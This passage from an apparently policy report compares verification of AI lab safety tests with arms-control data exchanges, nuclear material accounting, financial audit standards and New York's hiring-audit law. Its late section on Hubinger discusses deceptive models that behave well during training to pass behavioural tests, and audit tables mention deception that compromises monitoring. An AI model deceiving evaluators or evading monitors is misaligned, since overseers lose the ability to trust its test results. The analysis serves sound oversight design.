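The Pact rejected this offer and went back to older ideas about verification, according to a US statement of May 1986, also in the Reagan Library (1986). This suggests that the figures were not the main obstacle, since the offer should otherwise have brought a treaty much closer. The statement is one side's account, and Dean thought NATO was asking for too many inspections, but historians also point to obstacles other than the data. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson, 2013) cites April Carter's view that the greatest obstacle was incompatible strategic goals. NATO wanted Soviet troops out of Central Europe, while the Pact wanted above all to limit the West German army. Christoph Bluth, who studied newly opened archives, also writes that the East sought to constrain West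 Germany while preserving its own advantages.

The dispute over figures probably prolonged the talks and gave both sides a respectable reason not to settle. An agreed count would have removed that reason, but it probably would not have produced a treaty.

The Pact eventually decided to publish its figures. In July 1988 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, told his Pact colleagues that the figures had to be exact, because the other side already knew the Pact's strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks and would expose any false number (*Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting*, 1988). The Pact published detailed data for the first time in January 1989, still claiming "rough parity" (Los Angeles Times, *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*). Yazov's reason for accuracy was that outsiders could check the figures, so it applies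 less to a lab that holds the only logs of its tests.

The treaty on conventional forces in Europe that followed in 1990 limited tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment instead of soldiers. A tank is much easier to define than a member of the ground forces. Nelson attributes the treaty's durability to its intrusive confidence-building measures, although Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

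### How START and New START exchanged data

The United States and the Soviet Union did better with long-range nuclear weapons. START, which they signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Its successor, New START, took effect between the United States and Russia in 2011 and lowered the limits to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

New START's main text takes up about 22 pages, and the definitions in its protocol take up another 20. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* lists separate parts of the protocol on categories of data, notifications, inspections and telemetry. The table shows the main elements alongside what a lab might do.

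| Element | New START's rule | Nearest equivalent for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data | A database of the number, type and location of weapons, with an update every six months | A register of models, versions and safety tests |
| Unique identifiers | A number for each missile and heavy bomber, which inspectors may confirm | A hash of each model's weights |
| Notifications | A set message for each kind of change | A set notice when the lab changes a model or loses a log |
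| Inspections | Up to 18 a year for each side | Visits by an auditor who chooses which records to open |
| Telemetry | Flight measurements from up to five missile tests a year | Full transcripts of a few tests |

New START let Russia and the United States keep some data private. It capped how much they shared of the most sensitive item, telemetry, which is the stream of measurements that a missile sends during a test flight. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2021) describes the treaty's verification system as less costly and complex than START's. But New START also required each side to declare how many warheads sat on each deployed missile or bomber, which no earlier arms-control treaty had required, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

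Inspectors could test such a declaration with very little access. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted. Suppose that one missile in ten carried more than its declared number. Ten such checks, each on a missile chosen at random, would expose at least one false declaration with probability

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

A country planning to cheat would have to accept those odds every year. The hosts had to declare the number before the inspectors picked a missile, since otherwise the hosts could have adjusted the number to match. For the same reason, a lab has to submit its hashes before an auditor picks a sample.

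The negotiators also accepted a count they knew was inaccurate. Under New START, each heavy bomber counts as one warhead, although it can carry many more. Bombers normally had no nuclear weapons on board for inspectors to count, so using a fixed number avoided an argument that nobody could have settled. Labs and regulators could similarly agree to count missing trials as successful attacks. This would sometimes be unfair to the lab, but both sides would get the same total from the same records.

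#### A message for every kind of change

START gave each type of notification a number. In the State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol START Treaty*, number 4 reports a change in the data caused by the accidental loss of a weapon, number 5 reports that a weapon is beyond repair, and number 20 gives the identifiers of certain mobile missiles. The annex lists all three as information the parties may not freely release, so they had agreed who could read each type of notification before anyone sent one.

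The notice of accidental loss would be especially useful for AI labs. In the October dispute, the lab had deleted the transcripts four months before the regulator learned they were gone. If the lab had been required to report the loss within a few days, the auditor could have asked about backups while they still existed. Labs would also find it easier to report mistakes promptly if the form treated occasional losses as expected.

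#### A commission for technical quarrels

No list of definitions covers every case, so New START also created a Bilateral Consultative Commission. Much of its work was routine. The commission's *New START BCC Plenary Statements* (2013) records a discussion of how to copy a submarine missile's identifier onto its launcher so that inspectors could access it. Its *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) set how many of the previous year's launches the telemetry exchange would cover.

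Either of these seemingly trivial questions could have become an accusation of cheating if the governments had had no routine place to raise it. The commission had no independent judge and could act only when both sides agreed, so it suited problems that both sides wanted to solve. A technical referee for labs and regulators would need more authority.

### When one side stops cooperating

By early 2023 the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections under New START. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia refused to let them resume in 2022, and in February 2023 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) calls the suspension legally invalid and says that Russia then withheld the required notifications, data updates and telemetry.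 Russia had also failed to convene the treaty's commission since 2022.

The telemetry exchange was especially easy to stop because the two sides had to agree each year on how many launches to cover, and they could not do so once Russia refused to meet. Inside Defense reports that the United States said it would not hand over telemetry unilaterally. The United States later withheld its own data updates and notifications in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

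No definition or form could keep the exchange going once Russia no longer wanted it. The same could happen to a voluntary arrangement between a lab and an evaluator, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn. A lab can't suspend the AI Act, though it could keep a model out of the EU.

An agreement should have as few parts as possible that need fresh consent each year, because those parts will fail first. It should also require the owner to give evidence to another party early. After the suspension, each government still had the data it had already received, but neither could compel the other to send more. Similarly, a hash or a copy lodged with an auditor in March would still be available during a dispute in October, whereas a promise to provide evidence on request might not be kept.

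### Balancing the books on nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Warheads can be counted one by one, but much of this material is powder or liquid, so the agency relies on a form of bookkeeping.

Under a standard safeguards agreement, the operator divides its plant into areas and keeps an account for each. The government sends the agency three kinds of report in a fixed layout. One records each change in the stock, another lists what the operator found when it physically measured the stock, and the last draws up the balance:

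material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Take a plant that starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 110 kg and measures 207 kg at the end. The balance is

200 + 120 − 110 − 207 = 3 kg.

The missing 3 kg does not prove theft, because every figure includes some measurement error. Suppose the combined error has a standard deviation of 1.5 kg. About two-thirds of the balances at an honest plant would then fall within 1.5 kg of zero, and a result of 3 kg would be unusual but not alarming. If inspectors raise an alarm only at three standard deviations, or 4.5 kg, an honest plant will almost never trigger it.

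How reliably the formula detects theft depends on how precise the measurements are. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. At this plant, someone who took 8 kg would trigger the alarm about 99% of the time. But if the standard deviation were 4 kg, the alarm would have to be set at 12 kg, and the same theft would trigger it only about 16% of the time.

Large plants make this harder. A plant that processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 1% would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors compensate by drawing up balances more often, measuring smaller areas separately, and using cameras and seals.

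A balance also covers only the material that a country has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA checks declarations for both correctness and completeness. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the agency's analysis of samples pointed to several operations, and therefore to undeclared plutonium. The inspectors found this discrepancy by comparing the declaration with physical traces that the government had not recorded, much as a ledger kept outside an agent's harness can expose a false log.

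### The same balance for computing hours

An auditor could use the same formula when checking a lab's computing bills. The following account is only an illustration with invented numbers, and no regulator requires one. Suppose a lab runs its safety tests on a cloud service and pays in advance for chip-hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour. It starts the month with credit for 50,000 and buys 200,000 more. Its registered tests use 180,000, and the cloud company reports 62,000 left at the end. The unaccounted hours are

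50,000 + 200,000 − 180,000 − 62,000 = 8,000.

At 20 chip-hours per trial, a gap of 8,000 chip-hours would be enough for 400 trials that the lab never registered, but the hours might also have gone to crashed jobs. If the balance in ordinary months has a standard deviation of 2,000 chip-hours around zero, this gap is four standard deviations, and the auditor should ask for an explanation. The cloud company supplies the figures for purchases and closing credit, so the lab can't hide a gap just by changing those figures.

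A lab that owns its chips has no stock of chip-hours to measure, because it can't store unused hours. It would have to account for idle time instead, and the auditor would need a trustworthy meter. As in a large plutonium plant, even a small percentage error can hide a large quantity. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 1% error is 720,000 chip-hours a month, enough for 36,000 hidden trials. A separate account for safety tests would help, although a lab could still run secret tests from another account.

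The units are also less uniform. A kilogram of plutonium is much the same everywhere, but a new chip may do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. A balanced account also doesn't show what the lab ran, so it can give reason to ask about missing trials but isn't enough to settle the question.

### Why models are harder to count than missiles

A missile takes months or years to build, and its identifier refers to that missile alone. A hash identifies the content of a file, so every copy of a model has the same hash. An auditor can use the hash to establish which model a lab tested, but not how many copies exist or who has them.

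Models also change much faster than missiles. An update every six months was frequent enough for missiles, but a lab may change a system prompt or a safety filter overnight, and OpenAI's agents carried out their attack on Hugging Face in three days. An AI format would have to rely more on automatic notices of each change, with periodic declarations to check that none is missing.

Arms-control exchanges were also reciprocal. Russia and the United States each had missiles to declare and inspectors to send, so if one refused to cooperate, the other could refuse too. A regulator has no models of its own to show a lab. It can impose fines, which may well be a stronger tool, but a lab has less reason to trust a process that puts only its own secrets at risk.

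Finally, each side could supplement its inspections by watching the other's bases by satellite, and New START prohibited interference with that surveillance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable way of detecting harmful outcomes before they happen, because methods for examining a model's internals do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

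The same paper describes how inspectors handled a similar problem under an earlier treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but the two carried different numbers of warheads. Inspectors could therefore tell them apart by measuring radiation through the casing, without opening the missile. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a test that confirms one agreed fact about a model and reveals nothing else. Cryptographic proofs and secure enclaves now in development are intended to do this.

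### What proposals for AI treaties borrow

Most proposals for verifying international agreements on AI count chips, which resemble missiles much more than AI models do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would concentrate AI chips in declared facilities, where inspectors could confirm that the chips were present and see what they were doing. It cites START, whose inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and adopts the ban on interfering with the other side's surveillance. According to the paper, large data centres should be fairly easy to verify, since intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. Verifying smaller ones would depend more on each government's own oversight.

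*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. Unique chip identifiers would make these checks easier. The narrow scope is meant to protect trade secrets. It also reflects the experience of the Cold War, when Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms-control agreements. Shavit's earlier design, which pairs chip inspections with training transcripts, also relies on random sampling.

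Arms-control history gives some reason for caution about relying on formal rights to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that nobody has ever carried one out. The right may have deterred cheating, or governments may have found it too provocative to use. The European Commission's power to evaluate a model could also go unused if officials come to see it as a last resort. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and members have violated it.

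*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, also finds a more modest approach. Where formal verification is intractable, some researchers look to the norms, transparency measures and expert networks that also helped restrain the nuclear powers. Others doubt that institutions can keep pace with AI at all.

Counting chips suits a treaty that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. It would help little in the October dispute, which is about what the lab did with its chips, since nobody doubts that it had enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* offers a more useful idea for that dispute. It argues that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready, and that the same approaches could apply to domestic regulation of companies. A regulator that can send someone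 to the lab to watch a random sample of trials does not have to wait for efficient cryptographic proofs.

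## What do financial reporting and auditing standards teach?

Financial auditors rarely see the events they check. They work mostly from records that the company made about itself, yet investors rely on their conclusions. This is possible partly because standard-setters fixed the rules on evidence before any particular dispute arose.

Those rules come in three layers. Suppose a company sells a one-year subscription for $1,200 on 1 December and closes its books on 31 December. Accounting rules determine what it must report. Under US GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles) and IFRS, the international equivalent, it reports only $100 of revenue for the year, because it has delivered one month of service. Auditing standards determine what evidence an auditor needs to believe the $100, such as the contract and proof of payment. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB)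 sets these standards for auditors of listed companies. Finally, a standard called XBRL determines how the company labels the figure so that software can find it.

Each layer can fail while the others work. A figure can be correctly labeled but false, or accurate under a rule that makes it misleading.

### Enough evidence, and good enough

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires evidence to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of a serious error is higher. To be appropriate, the evidence must be reliable and relevant to the claim. More evidence of the same kind can't make up for poor quality, so ten memos stating that a model passed its tests are hardly better than one.

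The relevance of evidence depends partly on which error the auditor is looking for. Companies are usually tempted to overstate their sales, so an auditor looks for recorded sales that never happened. With debts, the auditor looks for ones the company left out. The lab in the October dispute would want fewer successful attacks on its record, so its auditor should spend more time checking the 376 trials recorded as failures for successful attacks than checking the 24 recorded as successes.

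Under the standard, evidence is generally more reliable when:

- it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company
- the company has effective controls over the information
- the auditor obtained it directly
- it is an original document and not a copy

By this ranking, a computing bill that the cloud company sends straight to the auditor is better evidence than the same bill forwarded by the lab. When a company produced the information itself, as labs usually do, the auditor must test either whether it is accurate and complete or the controls meant to ensure that. Answers from staff are never enough on their own, so the engineer's email in the October dispute would not have established which model the lab released.

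The standard also describes seven ways to gather evidence, and all of them could be useful for checking the lab's promise.

| Procedure | With a company's accounts | With the lab's 400 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read contracts and invoices | Read transcripts |
| Observation | Watch staff count the stock | Watch some trials run |
| Inquiry | Question the finance team | Ask the testers why they allowed fifty steps |
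| Confirmation | Write to the bank about a balance | Ask the cloud company how many jobs ran |
| Recalculation | Add up the figures again | Count the successes and divide by 400 |
| Reperformance | Repeat a check that staff carried out | Grade some of the trials again |
| Analytical procedures | Compare sales with stock | Compare the computing bill with the number of trials |

An auditor may test every item, choose particular ones or draw a sample. But the PCAOB does not let auditors project results from hand-picked items onto the rest. Under the same rule, METR's investigators could not have projected results from the first 80 transcripts that OpenAI selected for them onto the rest.

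### A file that a stranger can follow

Auditors must also keep records of their own work. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, these records must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job understand what the team did, when it did it, what it found and who reviewed the work. The PCAOB adapted this test from a US government auditing standard, according to an appendix to *AS 1215*.

The test would be a useful addition to a list of required fields for AI transcripts, because nobody can foresee every field that will matter. It is also less demanding than the replication standard that New York's legislature passed in 2025, since the outsider only has to understand the work, not repeat it.

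Several of the standard's other rules would also suit a lab:

- The file must include significant information that contradicts the final conclusion.
- The auditor must assemble the complete file within 14 days of releasing the report. (The limit used to be 45 days, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024).)
- After that, nobody may delete anything. Anyone who adds a document must record their name, the date and the reason.
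- The auditor must keep the file for at least seven years.
- If the file doesn't show that the auditor did some piece of work, the auditor must prove it with other persuasive evidence, and a spoken explanation alone is not enough.

If a similar rule had applied, the lab would have had to complete its test file within two weeks of releasing the model in March. Deleting the transcripts in June would then have been a breach, whatever its motive.

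### Enron and the shredded files

American document retention rules became much stricter after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in partnerships. In October 2001, as the SEC began asking questions, a lawyer at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, reminded colleagues of the firm's document policy. Under that policy, staff had to keep only what supported the audit, but could not destroy anything relevant once someone threatened to sue. Staff shredded documents for weeks and stopped only after the SEC served a subpoena in November.

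A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, because the judge had not told jurors they could convict only if Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had lost nearly all its business. The case shows how hard it can be to punish a company for following, or appearing to follow, a routine policy of discarding files.

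Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB. Under the Act, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not begun, can go to prison for up to 20 years. Auditors who knowingly and wilfully break a separate duty to keep their papers face up to 10 years. The Act also required the new regulator to make auditors keep their files for at least seven years, as the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3* notes.

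The 20-year offence applies to more than auditors, so it would presumably cover a lab that destroyed test records to obstruct a federal inquiry. But like the harshest court sanctions for lost records, it requires intent, so it probably wouldn't cover routine deletion.

An auditor can keep documents and still not be independent. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid Andersen $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, which left Andersen auditing work it had helped design.

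### What happened when companies had to tag their accounts

The SEC's XBRL rule provides unusually good evidence of what happens when a regulator imposes a machine-readable format on thousands of companies. Since 2009 it has required companies to tag each figure in their financial statements with a label from a standard list, so that a program can find, say, every listed company's revenue.

The first filings often contained errors. *Does it add up?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2010) found that a quarter of the filings by the first 400 or so companies contained figures that did not add up in the way the tags implied, mainly because of confusion over debits and credits. Another early check found about 18,000 errors in 1.6 million tagged facts, or just over 1%, according to the trade magazine CFO. Both results could be right, because a filing contains many facts and a single error makes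 it faulty. Trevor Harris, a Columbia professor who studied the early data, told CFO that people who tried to analyse it often found so many errors that they went back to commercial data services.

Free software checks helped a great deal. An industry committee published rules that flag likely mistakes, such as a negative number where only a positive one makes sense. CFA Institute's *SEC Filers’ Errors in XBRL Format Dropped 64%* (2016) reports the improvement, although the institute is a member of that committee. Mistakes remained common. The committee later found at least one error in 34% of recent filings, according to XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble*. Anyone who publishes a format for AI transcripts should release it with a program that checks transcripts for errors.

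#### Custom tags

A company may invent its own tag only when the standard list has nothing suitable. Custom tags make companies harder to compare. They averaged 19% to 21% of tags in 2020, depending on the type of company, according to the SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024). In 2024 the rate fell in every group except the largest companies, where it stayed flat. XBRL International's *Custom tags decline* (2025) suggests that the standard list may need to change to suit those companies.

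Research gives reasons both to discourage custom tags and to allow them. *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) found that companies with weak internal controls were more likely to create custom tags, and that companies used fewer after the SEC queried their filings. But *Extended XBRL Tags and Financial Analysts' Forecast Error and Dispersion* found that analysts made smaller forecast errors when companies used more custom tags. This result came from tags in the footnotes, where companies explain their particular circumstances. Custom tags in the main statements were associated with slightly larger errors.

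An AI format would need a similar compromise. Labs could add fields for new kinds of test but would have to explain each new field, and they would always report the model's identity, the number of attempts and the score in standard fields.

#### Who benefited, and what it cost

Tagging seems to have eventually helped smaller investors. *Leveling the Playing Field between Large and Small Institutions* (2017) found that small institutions' trading became more responsive to annual reports after the change, with a greater improvement than for large institutions. In the first year, though, the gap between buying and selling prices widened around the annual reports of companies that used the tags, perhaps because large investors were quicker to exploit the data. Research summarised by the American Accounting Association found that a newer version of XBRL, which puts the tags inside the readable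 document, narrowed that gap.

The format also changed what companies disclosed. *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2019) found that companies put more numbers in their footnotes once they had to tag them in detail. In a study of 5,000 annual reports, an AI misread 9.19% of items when it had XBRL data and 18.24% when it had plain text, according to Thomson Reuters' *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*. This matters for transcripts because AI will have to do most of the reading.

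Small companies objected to the cost of tagging their accounts. In February 2016 the House of Representatives passed a bill to exempt many of them. Supporters argued that the costs outweighed the benefits for small, innovative firms. Opponents replied that these firms had already learned to comply and might find it harder to raise money without tagged accounts (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information Processing Costs and Corporate Tax Aggressiveness* (2016)).

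The costs of machine-readable reporting turned out to be modest. The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) cites a 2018 survey in which small companies that outsourced the work paid a median of $2,500 a year. Their costs had fallen by 45% between 2014 and 2017. A survey of mostly larger companies found a median of $7,500 for each quarterly report. The hours involved are still in dispute. SEC staff estimate 53 hours of a company's own time per filing, whereas a survey of 26 companies by the US XBRL association found about 22.

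Developers with more than $500 million in revenue could easily afford sums like these. Tagging transcripts might cost more than tagging accounts, because the software has to capture the information during the test. But a lab that already uses a tool such as Inspect has done much of that work.

### Lehman followed a rule, and Wirecard forged the proof

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, made its debts look smaller with an arrangement called Repo 105. In an ordinary repo, a bank exchanges securities for cash and promises to buy them back within days. Accounting rules treat this as a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet. Lehman handed over securities worth at least $105 for every $100 in cash. It argued that, under the rule then in force, the extra margin meant it had given up control of the securities and could record a sale. It used the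 cash to repay other debts just before a quarter ended, then borrowed again to buy the securities back.

In mid-2008 this removed about $50 billion from the balance sheet. Lehman reported a net leverage ratio (a bank's assets compared with its own capital) of 12.1. The bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas, calculated that it would otherwise have been 13.9. The transactions were real, so there was no false entry for better records or tags to expose. The problem was the accounting rule, which standard-setters changed in 2011, and Lehman's decision not to tell investors what it was doing.

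An AI lab could do something similar. The lab in the example promised to count attacks that succeed "without human help". If it designed the test so that a person had to click a button once in every trial, no success would count, and 400 genuine transcripts would show perfect compliance. However, anyone who read the transcripts would see the click.

Wirecard, a German payments company, had the opposite problem. The accounting rule was clear that cash in the bank is an asset, but the cash was not there. In June 2020 its auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 accounts because two banks in the Philippines said that documents confirming €1.9 billion in deposits were false. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. EY had approved its accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that for three of those years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about large balances, and had relied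 on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard.

A hash or timestamp would have shown only that nobody had altered the forged Wirecard documents since the forger finished them. How a document reaches the auditor matters much more. The PCAOB, whose standards did not govern the Wirecard audit, defines a confirmation as a written reply that comes directly from the outside party. It also says that auditors need not be experts in authenticating documents. When a company passes on electronic information it received from outsiders, a newer PCAOB rule requires the auditor to test whether the company changed it, or to test the controls that should prevent changes. WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025) reports that the rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

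### Four levels of assurance for AI

Financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, yet many people wrongly believe that an audit guarantees there is none. Brundage, who works at the auditing institute AVERI, and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make clear how much an AI audit has ruled out.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it can detect | What it may miss | Cost |
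|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks and reads some internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, sampling logs and interviewing staff | Sloppiness and selective use of favourable results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
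| 3, high | Monitors the whole company for years, with full access to its models | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Adds checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

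Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

The October dispute calls for roughly level 2, where an auditor could repeat some of the lab's tests and confirm that it had followed its own release rule. The auditor might also notice that the lab had chosen 400 favourable trials out of 500, but only if the other 100 had left traces in the records the auditor sampled. If the lab had hidden them carefully, an audit below level 3 might not find them. If a lab refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference, as existing auditing standards allow.

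Auditors also have an international standard, ISAE 3000, for checking claims that are not about past financial results, such as a company's greenhouse gas emissions. The auditor assesses the claim against criteria that must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An auditor providing reasonable assurance gives an opinion that the company met the criteria, while one providing limited assurance does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise.

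A promise to run 400 trials and withhold the model if more than 10% succeed would probably meet that test, once the lab had defined a trial and a success, but a claim that a model is safe would not. An accounting firm with expert help could therefore check some of a lab's promises under an existing standard, and could perhaps do so for Illinois's annual audits. AI has some rules for evidence and some file formats, but it has no equivalent of GAAP. Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI as a whole.

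### Where the analogy is weakest

Financial accounts are measured in money, so an auditor can add up the errors and judge whether the total is material, meaning large enough to matter to an investor. An auditor can't add a 6% success rate at hacking to a 2% success rate at planning a biological attack, because safety results have no common unit. Brundage and colleagues note that there isn't yet agreement even on how large a change in a model should trigger a new audit.

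A specific promise can provide a unit for judging how much an error matters. The lab could have had 16 more successes without breaking its promise, so grading errors would change the verdict only if they hid more than 16. An auditor who found three errors could report them and still conclude that the lab had complied. The unit applies only within that one promise, but this is still a good reason for labs to put numbers in their promises.

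Financial auditors can usually find an independent record of a transaction. A customer's payment, for example, appears in the customer's accounts and at both banks. A safety test may leave no record outside the lab except a computing bill, so auditors of AI will have to rely more on the lab's internal controls or on a second record-keeper of the kind Zhao requires.

Financial auditing has been a profession since the nineteenth century, whereas AI has a handful of specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, and a few government institutes. Many people with the right skills own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning such shares but let other experts help if they disclose their holdings.

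AI auditors will also find it difficult to stay independent of their clients. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A firm whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and there are few frontier developers to share among several firms. AI auditors will probably need other kinds of clients, a higher limit, or someone other than the lab to pay them.

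## What are the strongest reasons not to fix formats early?

A critic could accept that courts, inspectors and auditors benefit from agreed formats for evidence and still think it is too soon to fix them for AI. Financial auditors settled their rules over many decades, whereas labs have been testing models for dangerous abilities for only a few years. An early format might exclude better evidence, reward companies that game it, discourage record-keeping or suit the largest labs. It might also produce paperwork that meets the rules but contains little useful information, as an AI law in New York City already has.

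### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers in the city that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants must have an independent auditor check each tool every year for racial and sex bias, and must publish a summary of the results. The main statistic is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

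For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered. Of 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

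Official enforcement was weak too. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city agency has since committed to adopting most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

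The published audits often had little to say about bias. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined every one they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. They found that:

- 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants
- 86% gave no date on which the employer first used the tool, although the law requires one
- 54% contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's own definition
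- 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of real applicants, and in some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random

Missing data can change the result. Suppose that 50 more people applied in the example above without giving their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it advanced 40 of 150 women. If it advanced all 50, it advanced 90 of 150. With the men's rate still at 0.5, the ratio for women could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure was 28%.

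The law lets auditors pool data from several users of the same tool, so an employer could also comply by publishing an audit that contained little or none of its own data. As with Lehman's Repo 105, a company could follow the rule and still mislead readers.

Local Law 144 is weaker evidence against fixing formats early than it seems, though, because the city specified very little of the format. It prescribed a statistic but no file type, and it kept no central archive, so some employers replaced each old audit with the new one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a standard machine-readable format that includes the tool's version number, its date of first use and the period the data cover. They also recommend that employers keep old audits and submit each new one to the enforcement agency.

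These changes would have fixed the lost audits and many of the gaps. But the law already required the date of first use, so a format would have helped only if somebody had rejected files that lacked the date. A format also wouldn't have corrected a poor measure. For tools that score applicants, auditors report how many in each group scored above the median, but employers set their own cut-offs. Equal shares of men and women could score above the median while very different shares score in the top 10%, where a selective employer looks.

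### Better evidence may come later

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that an early standard could make deception harder to deal with. Catching a deceptive model means outwitting a capable adversary that is trying to pass the test. Training a model so that it never becomes deceptive may be easier, because it doesn't necessarily require this. Hubinger feared that the field would settle on tests in which an outsider only observes the finished model's behaviour, without saved checkpoints or tools for looking inside. If passing such tests became synonymous with safety, it might be impossible to get labs to put real effort into preventing deception.

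The argument applies to some claims much more than others. Hubinger thinks behavioural tests can work for abilities, a distinction he returns to in *When can we trust model evaluations?* Fine-tuning pushes a model to reveal its abilities, but it doesn't push a deceptive model to reveal its deception, because a model that acts well only during training already scores as highly as an honest one. A format based on behavioural tests would therefore suit the lab's promise about breaking into networks, provided the evaluator could fine-tune the model, but it would be a poor way to check a claim that the model would never undermine its developers.

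Hubinger's own remedy suggests how to avoid the problem. He would keep behavioural tests but also require the developer to show that it understands what kind of model it has trained and why. The standard would not prescribe a method, and it would become stricter as models became more capable. An evidence format could likewise list the minimum records for each claim and let labs or regulators add other kinds of evidence. It could also make lock-in less likely by requiring labs to keep checkpoints, because a method for detecting deception invented in 2028 could be tried on a 2026 model only if somebody had kept the model.

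Leaving room for better evidence doesn't guarantee that anyone will supply it. Hubinger concedes that nobody knows what would prove that a developer understands its model. One candidate technique, causal scrubbing, tests an explanation by checking whether the parts of the model it names are enough to produce a behaviour. A lab could pass that test with the useless explanation that every part matters for everything.

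Labs may also get into the habit of providing only the evidence on a minimum list, even if the list is open and regulators review it every year. Local Law 144 allowed auditors to check for discrimination by age or disability, but Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the categories the law required.

### Volkswagen and the predictable test

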